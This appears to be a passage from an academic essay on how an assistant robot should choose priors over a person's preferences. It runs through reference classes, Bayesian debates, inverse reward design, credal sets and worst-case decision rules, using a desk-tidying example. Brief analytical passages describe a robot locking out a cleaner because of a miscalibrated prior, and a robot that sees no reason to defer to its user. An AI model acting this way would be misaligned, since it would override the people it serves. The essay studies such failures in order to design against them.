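Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class contains the other. If every lawyer were a customer, the robot should use the figure for lawyers. But neither of Alice's classes contains the other, and there are no statistics for lawyers who are customers. Even when such statistics exist, "reliable" needs a definition. If the service finds four lawyers among its customers and three of them want tidy desks, it is unclear whether 75% is a reliable figure.

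Partial pooling is the statistician's way of avoiding that yes-or-no question. It estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own records and what one would expect from similar groups:

estimate = (y + κm) / (n + κ),

where n is the number of people observed in the group, y is the number who wanted tidy desks, m is the rate one would expect from the other groups, and κ says how many observations that expectation is worth. With y = 3, n = 4 and m = 50%, a κ of 1 gives 70%, and the robot tidies. A κ of 10 gives 57%, and it doesn't.

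With records on many groups, one can estimate κ from how much the groups differ. If they hardly differ, κ should be large. Estimating κ this way makes partial pooling better than picking one class, and hierarchical models do it automatically. But two groups are far too few to estimate κ, and when n is zero the formula returns m, which depends on the assumptions in the table. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) deals with a related difficulty in recommending items to new users. Its system sorts past users into groups by how they responded, doesn't know which group a newcomer belongs to, and so averages over the possibilities. It also fixes κ at one value for everyone, so that a group doesn't gain influence just because the company recorded more about it. These choices are sensible, but they still rest on judgment.

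The robot could instead ask Alice. If she answers truthfully, it will tidy only when it should. Under the 70% prior, asking raises the expected value from 0.04 to 0.28, and under the 30% prior from 0 to 0.12. If interrupting her reduces this value by less than 0.12, both robots should ask, and their disagreement about lawyers no longer affects what they should do.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from past users which preferences tend to go together, for example that people who like detailed explanations often like worked examples. It then asks a new user up to five questions, choosing each by how much the answer should reveal about their other preferences. In tests with simulated users, its responses matched their preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement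 learning. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that, after someone makes a choice, puts into words what it would infer about their preferences and lets them correct it. The corrections go into a prior centered on what the person said.

Asking makes the prior matter less, but doesn't remove the need for one. Bose and colleagues' system could ask about only five of fifteen possible preferences, and it used patterns in the population both to choose the questions and to fill in the other ten. They also cite a finding that 29% of leading models' attempts to draw out users' preferences led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic one. People also sometimes answer badly, and in the flight study participants' choices often conflicted with the preferences they had just stated. For a desk, though, asking is the best reply available, and spending a week estimating lawyers'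 preferences instead would probably be a waste of time.

### Treating Alice as typical

Even an accurate prior can seem unfair. If the robot ignores Alice's untidy desk because she is a lawyer, she could complain that it judged her by what other people want. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known legal example in 1977. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them paid, there is a 50.1% probability that any given spectator did not pay. Yet it would seem wrong for a court to order one of them to pay on that basis alone, because the figure describes the crowd and not what that person did.

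The complaint is weaker against a prior than against a verdict, because a prior is only the robot's starting point and Alice can correct it. The robot also has to treat her as typical of some group. If it ignores her profession, it treats her as a typical customer, and if it ignores that too, as a typical human being. But people with unusual tastes have to keep correcting the robot, while people with common tastes get good service from the first day. In the flight study, the further a simulated user's preferences were from Gemma's prior, the worse Gemma served that user, even after five rounds.

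Designers can reduce this problem without giving up on data by keeping the prior wide enough for a few choices to outweigh it. They can also leave out facts such as age and gender, and the experiments by Arcanjo and colleagues suggest that this may reduce accuracy only slightly. On five of the seven datasets, adding facts about the person to the hierarchical prior improved its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points or not at all. The two large gains were for London trips, where the facts included whether someone had a driving license, and for beer, where they included what the person usually drank. Few people would mind an assistant using those facts. The language model did slightly worse on four datasets when it was given facts about the person. All the datasets cover consumer choices, so the results may not hold for religion or medical care.

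Common values deserve more probability when the robot is estimating what an unknown person wants, but it doesn't follow that they matter more. Once the robot knows that Alice wants her piles left alone, it is irrelevant that 70% of customers disagree with her.

The distinction is harder to keep when one decision affects everyone. Suppose 70% of the staff in an office would gain 0.4 from tidying a shared table and 30% would lose 0.8. If gains and losses can be compared between people, tidying is worth 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.04 per person, the same as for Alice under the 70% prior. For Alice's desk, the 30% is the chance of being wrong about her, which the robot can reduce by watching her or asking. At the shared table, the 30% are colleagues who would lose their piles, and more evidence wouldn't change that. A designer who uses a population's preferences as a prior for such decisions has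 adopted a rule for settling conflicts between people, and surveys of what they want can't show that the rule is fair.

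## Treating the prior as the designer's judgement

Surveys could not settle whether the robot should treat Alice as a customer or as a lawyer, so somebody had to decide. Subjective Bayesians would have expected this, because they think every prior is somebody's opinion, including priors that come from symmetry, simplicity or customer records.

In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) argued that a uniform prior is as specific a belief as any other and shouldn't be treated as the absence of an opinion. Not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. De Finetti didn't object to people adopting a uniform prior, as long as they accepted that they had chosen an opinion.

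In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) allowed two reasonable people with the same evidence to disagree, whereas Jaynes did not. Savage admitted that he had no strong argument that further principles would never bring them to agree. But he insisted that until someone produced such principles, we must be prepared for reasoning to leave some disagreements unresolved.

### What coherence rules out

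Subjective Bayesians require coherence, which they usually explain with bets. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to "Alice wants her desk tidied" and 0.6 to "she doesn't". It would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if the first statement is true and the other worth a dollar if the second is. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the robot loses 20 cents whatever Alice wants. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 avoid this loss, but so do 0.01 and 0.99, and coherence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

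Many subjectivists also accept that no live possibility should get a probability of zero. Statisticians call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. No evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, but if w = 0.8 starts at one in a million, 11 consecutive days of tidying will persuade the robot (with β = 2).

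The rule constrains the designer very little, since a probability of one in a million has the same effect as zero on the robot's first day. The designer also has wide discretion over what counts as "live". Savage allowed people to leave out states of the world that they regard as virtually impossible, and a designer who never thought of a possibility has in effect given it a probability of zero.

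### The argument over the word "objective"

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published James Berger's defense of objective priors alongside Michael Goldstein's defense of subjective ones, with comments from other statisticians. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called the objective methods a "dangerous heresy", admitting that his language was deliberately dramatic. Kadane (2006) made a more useful complaint in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?* He pointed out that the objectivists' rules contradict one another, and asked whether a list of recommended priors would rest on any principle or only on the preferences of the people who drew it up. Statisticians who call a prior personal have to persuade others that it is reasonable, but in Kadane's view, calling it objective is a way to get consent without giving reasons.

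Goldstein uses an example to show why he thinks personal judgement belongs in science. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry says he can foresee coin tosses. Each gets nine out of ten right. If a real ability means being right 90% of the time, this result is about 40 times as probable for someone with the ability as for someone who is guessing. If you gave Joan an even chance of having her ability before the test, and Harry one chance in 10,000, you should now be about 98% sure of hers but only 0.4% sure of his. For the same reason, a robot should suspect its microphone more when it hears what sounds like "burn the papers" than when it hears "tidy the papers".

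Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that using an objective prior means answering an easier question than the one people asked, perhaps what a visitor from another planet would conclude. With plenty of data, the two answers may be nearly the same, and using an objective prior then saves a lot of work.

Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied that courts need objective methods because they should be able to separate what the data show from an expert's prior opinion. He would still admit a scientifically established distribution, such as the known frequency of a genetic trait. Goldstein cited the trial of a British mother whose two baby sons had died. An expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths in such a family at one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of a single death, about one in 8,500, which assumes that deaths in the same family are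 independent. The court wrongly convicted her. Goldstein fears that an "uninformative" prior deep inside a complicated model could cause essentially the same error, which would be much harder to detect.

Both are partly right. Opinions should be kept apart from data where possible, but labelling an opinion doesn't separate it from the data if it is built into the method. Fienberg adds in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?* that likelihoods are also subjective and hard to separate from priors. The robot's β, for instance, is somebody's judgement about how often Alice makes mistakes.

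A subjective prior should still be checked against outcomes. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, holds that all Bayesian work is subjective but should be calibrated as well as coherent, so that, for example, things given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. If a designer's robots assign a 70% probability to each of a thousand customers wanting a tidy desk, the designer can check whether about 700 of them wanted one.

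### Simulating people from a prior

Designers can also test a prior before any customer has met the robot. In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue that a prior has no practical meaning until it is paired with a model of the data. They discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the other children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior on the difference, these data imply a 99.2% chance that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls differs between human groups by only around half a point or less. With a prior that allows for differences of about that size, the estimate falls from 8 points to 0.2. A flat prior would have done no harm if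 the true difference could plausibly have been 5 points or more, since 3,000 people are enough to measure that.

Gelman and colleagues suggest testing any prior by asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" To answer this, we draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate the behavior it predicts, and repeat this many times. For Alice's desk, let t again be the utility of tidying minus the utility of leaving, in units that make β equal to 1. A designer who knows little about her might choose a very wide bell curve centered on zero, believing that a wide prior assumes little. The table shows what kind of people three such priors produce.

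| Standard deviation of t | Simulated people who tidy on 10% to 90% of days | Simulated people who tidy on under 1% or over 99% of days | Probability that Alice tidies again, after tidying once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 3 | 54% | 13% | 77% |
| 10 | 17% | 65% | 92% |

Under the widest prior, most people have extreme preferences about tidying desks, and a robot that has seen Alice tidy once is 92% sure that she will do it again. The designer probably didn't mean to claim either thing, but a standard deviation of 10 doesn't look wrong until one works out what behavior it implies.

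As in Stein's example, a prior can look neutral about each of 100 wants and still strongly favour a narrow range for the sum of their squared strengths. Simulation reveals this too. If the strength of each want has an independent bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the squares lies between about 74 and 130 in 95% of simulated people, so the designer has ruled out people who care about almost nothing without having considered them.

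Jeffreys's rule also uses the likelihood, but only to calculate the prior, whereas Gelman and colleagues use it to compare a prior with what people know about the subject. Their method requires someone to decide which simulated people look strange. It also can't detect errors that leave behavior unchanged, such as a prior that favors people who want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose badly.

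### The designer's reward as evidence

A designer's judgement can also be evidence that the robot weighs, instead of part of its prior. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that people who write reward functions make mistakes, especially about situations they didn't foresee. Their robot therefore treats the written reward, which they call a proxy, as an observation about the reward the designer intended. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behavior in the environment the designers had in mind.

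Let v be the list of true weights on features of the world, and let φ be the average features of the robot's behavior when it follows the proxy in the training environment. Then

P(v | proxy) ∝ P(v) × exp(β v·φ) / Z(v),

where β is the designer's reliability and Z(v) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written. P(v) is the prior. If the training environment contains no lava, then every possible weight on lava leads to the same behavior there, and the proxy is equally probable under all of them. The robot learns nothing about lava from the proxy, even if the proxy happens to give lava a weight.

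They tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the two easier versions, the robot could recognize each type of terrain. In one of these, its two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava. In the two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each square.

Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. When the two sensors disagreed, the robot headed for the target on which they agreed. The method worked almost as well in the harder version where the designer fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains. The robot that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook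 lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to work from the classifier's output, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted the behavior and to estimate the uncertainty about it.

The robots were cautious partly because they planned pessimistically. They drew several possible sets of weights from the posterior and chose the path that scored best under the worst of them. If the prior over the lava weight is symmetric around zero, a robot that maximized expected reward would give lava a weight of zero and drive across it whenever that saved time. The pessimistic robot avoids the lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The worst case also depends on which outcome counts as zero, so pessimistic planning needs a reference point.

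A pile of papers might be the equivalent of lava at Alice's desk. If the designer tested the robot only in offices without piles, the written reward carries no information about them, and the robot has to rely on its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a prior over v without arguing for it. They warn that the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

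### The reasons researchers give

Later work on reward learning often treats the prior just as briefly. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot combines them as independent pieces of evidence. The paper justifies this likelihood by assuming that the designer writes each proxy with only the true reward and that one environment in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior and a way to approximate the posterior. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes it as certain that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. This assumption is convenient, but it also limits how much can be at stake under any hypothesis.

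Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a reason for each of their priors. They try to infer from the behaviour of several agents acting together what each one wants and how much it cares about the others. An agent's total reward is its own reward plus λ times the average reward of its companions. The weight λ is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one.

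| Unknown | Prior | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | bell curve centered on zero | "generally safer" than assuming incentives in states that agents can't reach |
| Altruism, λ | uniform | lets the method explore the whole range |
| Behavior | centered on choosing every action equally often | without evidence, agents have no clear preference |
| Reliability, β | exponential | agents are mostly confident but sometimes inconsistent |

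In their randomly generated games, the agents' true altruism came from a uniform distribution, so a uniform prior was correct by construction. Their kitchen game is a better test. Three simulated chefs, working in pairs, all had a λ between −0.25 and 0, while the method allowed anything from −5 to 5. With 1,000 recorded episodes from all three pairs, the error in estimating λ was 0.8% of the error from random guessing. With the same number of episodes from one pair, it was 7.6%. The wide prior did little harm in the three-pair case because the evidence was plentiful and varied.

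Whether a prior centered on zero is safe depends on how zero compares with the known rewards. In these experiments the true rewards were all 0 or 1, so an unknown state with an expected reward of zero looked no better than the worst known one. But suppose a robot's rewards are mostly negative, and entering any room it knows annoys Alice by 1 unit. An unexplored room with an expected reward of zero would then look like the best place to go.

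### Belief or design choice

Being "generally safer" is a reason to use a prior, but not to believe it. If a prior represents a belief, the person who holds it should be willing to bet on it, and data about customers can show that it was wrong. If a designer picks a prior for its effects, such as steadier estimates or a robot that defers to people, the same data don't refute it, and a critic has to show that its effects are bad. The prior centered on zero that predicted Swiss train trips worse than chance failed as a belief, though someone might still defend it as a precaution.

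A prior chosen for its effect on one decision can cause problems when it influences others. Suppose a designer believes that Alice has w = 0.8 with probability 70%, which makes tidying worth 0.04. The designer wants a cautious robot and so installs 50% instead. Tidying now has an expected value of −0.20, and the robot leaves the desk alone, as intended. Then a cleaner arrives who will tidy the desk unless the robot locks the study. Locking the door is worth −0.4 if w = 0.8 and +0.8 if w = 0.4. Its expected value is −0.04 under the designer's beliefs but +0.20 under the installed prior. The robot therefore locks the cleaner out, even though the designer chose the prior to stop it from interfering.

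The designer would do better to install the 70% they actually believe and tell the robot to act only when it expects to gain at least 0.1. It would then neither tidy the desk nor lock the door. In general, caution works better in the decision rule than in the probabilities. But designers can't always keep the two separate, because few people have precise beliefs about thousands of possible preferences. Goldstein admits that even subjective Bayesians often use conventional priors that have only a limited relation to their beliefs. A designer who does this should test the prior on every kind of decision the robot will face.

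### Whose opinions does the robot have?

The main objection to applying the subjective view to machines is that a new robot has no opinions, only what somebody installed. De Finetti used "probability" to mean the belief a person actually has, and he thought people necessarily know their own beliefs. Under subjectivism, the designer may hold any coherent view of Alice, but it doesn't follow that the designer may make her live with a machine that acts on that view.

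Defenders can reply that people don't choose their first opinions either, and get many of them from parents and teachers. But people's upbringings differ, and so do their errors, whereas a company can put the same prior into a million homes. Kadane's demand that authors persuade their readers is also harder to meet here, because a reader can stop reading a paper whose prior seems unreasonable, but Alice may never learn what her robot assumed about her. Designers could at least publish their simulation results, since "most of our simulated customers are fanatics about desks" is easier to judge than a standard deviation.

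De Finetti also suggested looking for decision rules that people with different priors can all accept. Asking Alice first is one such rule, since it can be worthwhile under very different priors if interrupting her is little trouble. It then matters less whose prior the robot uses, though somebody still has to decide whose priors to consult.

### The value judgement inside the hypotheses

Even a prior that everyone accepts rests on an assumption about what human values are like. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) starts from Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to be. Alice may pick one option over another because of a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of her choice looks the same in each case. To deal with this, the designer of an assistance game assumes that Alice has a utility function, which the AI estimates from her behavior.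 Spizzirri argues that this still doesn't derive values from facts alone, because assuming a utility function is itself a value judgement.

The argument has less force for Alice's desk than for morality. What she wants done with her papers is largely a question of fact, and designers can openly state the value judgement that the robot should do what she wants. They still have to decide whether a passing wish counts as much as a considered one, and they can't determine that from her behavior. This limit matters more when a machine has to decide what is right, or whose wishes should prevail when people share a table.

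Spizzirri also relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin is right, no utility function fully represents what people value. Writing principles in words doesn't avoid the problem, since "be helpful and harmless" doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict. Philosophers still dispute Berlin's view, so it doesn't show, as Spizzirri claims, that the assumption of a utility function is false. But a designer who puts a prior over utility functions has taken a side in the dispute.

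Spreading the prior over many utility functions doesn't make it neutral. Suppose one of Alice's piles contains letters from her late mother, and she can't say whether keeping the pile as it is matters more than having room to work. A robot that gives each ranking a probability of one half assumes that one of them is correct and that more evidence could reveal which. If she has no ranking, the robot may keep looking for one.

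## Using a set of priors, or guarding against the worst case

If nobody can justify a single prior over what Alice wants, perhaps her robot shouldn't rely on one. Designers who reason from symmetry, simplicity or customer records can reach very different priors, and installing just one hides the disagreement. They could instead give the robot every prior they can't rule out. Or they could do without priors and limit how badly the robot can serve anyone whose preferences they consider possible.

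### Keeping many priors at once

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that together represent someone's beliefs. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce are also prominent defenders of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

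Suppose the designers can't decide whether to count Alice as a customer or as a lawyer. They could give the robot a set of priors in which w is either 0.8 or 0.4, with the probability of 0.8 taking every value from 0.3 to 0.7. If Alice then tidies once (with β = 2), that range becomes 0.64 to 0.91.

Joyce argues that a single probability can't show how much evidence it is based on. One cleaning robot might have records of 1,000 customers, half of whom wanted tidy desks, while another has no records and uses the principle of indifference. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the next customer wants a tidy desk. With credal sets, the first robot still has 0.5, but the second has the whole range from 0 to 1. Supporters of single priors reply that the difference shows up later, because data from one more customer would hardly change the first robot's probability but would change the second's a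 lot. That is true, but until that data arrives both robots value tidying at −0.2, so neither has a reason to be more careful than the other.

Credal sets also avoid the dispute between the designer who spread belief evenly over the weight w and the one who spread it evenly over the exchange rate r. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that no single distribution can represent suspended judgement about both a quantity and its inverse, but the set of all distributions can. Likewise, converting every distribution over w into a distribution over r gives the set of all distributions over r. But this set is the same under both descriptions because it excludes no distribution, so it leaves the probability that tidying is right anywhere from 0 to 1.

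A smaller set can represent a design team that disagrees. Suppose one designer thinks there is a 1/3 chance that Alice wants her desk tidied and a 1/3 chance that she wants her shelf tidied, while another puts both chances at 2/3. Both designers consider the two wishes independent. If the team averages the two priors, each wish gets a probability of 1/2, but the probability that she wants both is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. A robot with the averaged prior that learns Alice wants her desk tidied would therefore raise its probability for the shelf from 1/2 to 5/9, although both designers think the desk is irrelevant to the shelf. A robot that keeps the two priors separate doesn't make this inference.

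### Choosing with a set

For priors from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of tidying ranges from −0.44 to +0.04, so the robot needs another rule to choose an action.

One rule is to maximize worst-case expected utility. Leaving the desk is worth 0 under every prior and tidying could be worth as little as −0.44, so the robot leaves the desk alone. Another rule is to minimize worst-case regret, where an option's regret under a prior is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. Tidying could fall short by as much as 0.44 and leaving by as much as 0.04, so a robot that must pick one leaves the desk, and a robot that may randomize tidies with probability 1/12.

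Levi's rule is more permissive and lets the robot choose any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Here the robot may tidy the desk or leave it. Maximality, a rule explained in the forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, is still more permissive and excludes an option only if some other option beats it under every prior. Suppose the robot could also straighten the desk a little, gaining 0.375 units of neatness and losing 1 unit of undisturbed papers. With priors from 0.1 to 0.9, this is never the best option, so Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality allows it, because neither tidying fully nor leaving the desk beats it under every prior.

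Now suppose w can be anything from 0 to 10/11, and the set contains every prior over that range. The worst prior for any option puts all its probability on a single w, so the robot is in effect guarding against each possible Alice separately. Tidying is worth −2 if w = 0 and 8/11 (about 0.73) if w = 10/11.

| Rule | Tidying at its worst | Leaving at its worst | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
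| Worst-case utility | worth −2 | worth 0 | leaves the desk |
| Worst-case regret | falls short by 2 | falls short by 0.73 | tidies with probability 4/15 |
| Any option some prior favors | – | – | either |

To find the 4/15, let q be the probability of tidying. If w = 0, the expected regret is 2q. If w = 10/11, it is (1 − q) × 8/11. Raising q increases the first and decreases the second, so the worst-case regret is lowest when they are equal, which gives q = 4/15 and a regret of 8/15, or about 0.53.

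Like the pessimistic planning in Lavaland, worst-case utility depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the designers had scored a tidied desk as 0 and leaving as 2 − 3w, leaving could be worth −0.73 and tidying would always be worth 0, so the robot would tidy. Regret avoids this flaw because it depends only on differences between options. (It does depend on the scale of each utility function.)

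Regret can instead depend on which options are available. Suppose the robot can't randomize, so it leaves the desk alone. Then Alice rents a storage unit, and the robot could move everything there, gaining 5 units of neatness and losing 15 of undisturbed papers. If w = 10/11, storage is worth 3.18. Leaving the desk alone could now fall short of the best option by 3.18, while tidying could fall short by at most 2.45. Adding storage therefore makes the robot switch to tidying, even though it doesn't choose storage.

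### The least favorable prior

Worst-case reasoning also leads back to a particular prior. If an opponent could choose the distribution from which w is drawn, the choice that makes the robot's regret as high as possible is called the least favorable prior. For the desk, this prior puts probability 11/15 (about 0.73) on w = 10/11 and 4/15 (about 0.27) on w = 0. The average w is then 2/3, so tidying the desk and leaving it alone are equally good, and the robot's expected regret is 8/15 whatever it does. No behavior can therefore guarantee a lower expected regret, which proves that tidying with probability 4/15 is optimal.

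It would be a mistake to use this prior as the robot's belief. After seeing Alice tidy once, the robot would be 99% sure that she cares about almost nothing but neatness, because the prior leaves out people with less extreme values. The prior also changes with the task. At the shelf, where tidying gains 1 unit of neatness and loses 1 of undisturbed papers, the least favorable probability of w = 10/11 is 0.55, though Alice is the same person. And because tidying and leaving are tied at the desk, the prior alone gives the robot no reason to prefer tidying 4/15 of the time to always tidying, even though always tidying could have a regret of 2.

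Maximum entropy is a special case of this reasoning. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, consider a forecaster who announces probabilities q and loses −log q(x) when x is true. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given set. If the set meets fairly general conditions, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the maximum entropy distribution in that set. Flemming Topsøe had shown this in 1979.

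The proof is short when the forecaster knows only the average of some quantity. The maximum entropy distribution p* is then exponential in that quantity, so the log loss −log p*(x) is a constant plus a multiple of it. The expected loss from forecasting p* is therefore the same under every distribution with that average, and equals the entropy of p*. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if p* is the truth, so its worst case is worse too.

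For example, the robot with three hypotheses, w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, knows that the average of w is 0.6. If it announces the maximum entropy probabilities, its expected log loss is 1.01 whichever distribution with that average is true. Announcing 0, 2/3 and 1/3 could instead lead to an infinite loss, because w might be 0.2, which was given zero probability.

This is a better argument for maximum entropy than an appeal to ignorance, because it identifies what the rule protects against. But it depends on the logarithmic loss, and Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss has its own entropy. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the announced probabilities and what happened. Zero-one loss charges 1 for naming the wrong hypothesis. Squared error charges the squared distance between a guess at w and the truth. With the average fixed at 0.6, the distributions that maximize the corresponding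 entropies are:

| Loss | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Zero-one | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Squared error | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

For squared error, the entropy is the variance, so the rule puts all the probability at the ends of the range. The result is one of the lopsided distributions that maximum entropy was supposed to exclude.

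Logarithmic loss suits someone who is compressing data or betting repeatedly with a growing fortune, but Alice's loss when her robot misjudges her isn't logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy, and they warn that maximizing the other entropies conflicts with Bayesian updating in the same way.

### Worst cases and conflicting evidence in reward learning

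Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, applied the idea of a least favorable prior to machines that must act without knowing which of several reward functions is correct. Repeatedly retraining a machine on the reward function where it currently does worst can make it alternate between behaviors without settling. If the goal might be at either end of a line, the machine is trained to go to one end, the method moves the goal to the other, and the machine is trained to go back.

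They avoided this with a procedure called fictitious play. The machine trains against the average of all the priors chosen so far, and each new prior is the worst one for the average of the machine's past policies. In a test, a simulated point had to cross a square with nine zones, any one of which might carry a bonus or penalty of 10. The method soon found a policy that maximized the worst-case reward, while the simpler method never settled on one. Neither succeeded with a simulated car, which is harder to steer. The least favorable prior concentrated penalties on the corner and center zones, like a barricade. The method assumes that the designer has listed every possible reward function (18 in this test), so it doesn't protect against a penalty that nobody listed.

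*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) deals with conflicting evidence. In its example, a woman says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words is confident she wants toast, and one that learns from her actions is confident she wants cake. If a robot multiplies the two likelihoods, every hypothesis looks very improbable, and the most probable one may be meaningless. Because at least one system has a wrong model of her, Krasheninnikov et al. would rather have the robot retreat to a broader distribution.

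They set out four requirements for the distribution. It should include every reward function that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, as well as the trade-offs in between. If one source indicates that Alice wants the fastest flight and the other that she wants the cheapest, the robot should consider that she might want a flight of moderate price and length, and ask her. Where both sources lead to the same behavior, most of the distribution should lead to it too. Finally, behavior suited to each source should be about equally probable.

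Multitask Inverse Reward Design looks for reward functions that would explain behavior in between what the two sources recommend. It extends earlier work that treats a designer's written reward as evidence. In a small simulated world, it balanced caution and usefulness well, and a variant was more likely to include the true reward. But no method could avoid a trade-off in which the more a robot relies on what its sources agree on, the worse it does when both are wrong. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so if neither source has a feature for "letters from her mother", the broader distribution won't either. The method still produces a single distribution, and the robot maximizes expected reward under it.

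*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, uses no prior. It models a person and an assistant who interact over T rounds. The person's preferences may change from round to round in any pattern that doesn't depend on what the two of them do. Regret is the difference between their total reward and that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight.

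In their method, the person plans for both players, follows her own half of the plan, and rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each action she might take, and each procedure adapts when her plan changes. Over T rounds, together they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall averages about 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, ignoring factors that depend mainly on the number of actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e with a shortfall that shrinks per round, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

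The guarantee holds for any prior because it relies on other assumptions instead. There are finitely many possible preferences, and every reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much reward one mistake can lose. The assistant also sees the reward after each round. In the desk example, Alice would have to report how satisfied she was every time, on a scale that the robot could trust. The guarantee covers only the total over many rounds, so the robot could still ruin her papers on the first day.

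### When Alice has no ranking

All these methods assume that Alice has one true reward function, at least at any given moment. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that people often have several conflicting utility functions and no settled way of combining them. For example, Alice might have one utility function that assigns +1 to tidying away her mother's letters, because it makes room to work, and another that assigns it −1.

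If she has to choose, she may weigh the two differently each time. Suppose the weight on room to work averages 0.6 and typically varies by about 0.1. She tidies whenever it exceeds 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility function would conclude that she wants the letters put away and that she makes a mistake the other 16% of the time.

This can give the robot a reason not to defer to Alice. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyze, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or let Alice decide. If it is certain of her utility function and believes that she makes random mistakes, letting her decide is never best. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options. The robot then learns several utility functions and ranks one action above another only when the first does better under all of them (they also analyze a looser rule). If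 Alice makes no mistakes, no action beats letting her decide. When neither of two actions is better under every utility function, the robot remains undecided.

Critics had said that such a robot should use sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that how a machine learns is a separate question from what it learns. Their robot has one precise prior, a Gaussian process, over pairs of utility functions, and it favors functions that vary smoothly. This is a sensible way to represent someone who has no ranking, but designers must still choose how many utility functions she might have and how smooth they are.

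### Paralysis and widening beliefs

Cautious robots are often criticized for never doing anything, and the robot that guards against every w from 0 to 10/11 is an extreme case. Because Alice's choices are noisy, watching her tidy can never rule out w = 0, so under worst-case utility the robot leaves her desk alone forever. A credal set can have the same problem. If it contains every prior that gives w = 0.8 a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then after any number of observations it still contains probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Philosophers such as Lyon (2017) call this the inductive learning problem.

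A robot with a narrower set of priors does learn from what Alice does. If the priors range from 0.01 to 0.99, tidying is the better choice under every prior in the set once Alice has tidied four days in a row. Until then, a robot that is undecided about the desk can still ask her. If interrupting her is little trouble, asking is worthwhile under every prior from 0.3 to 0.7.

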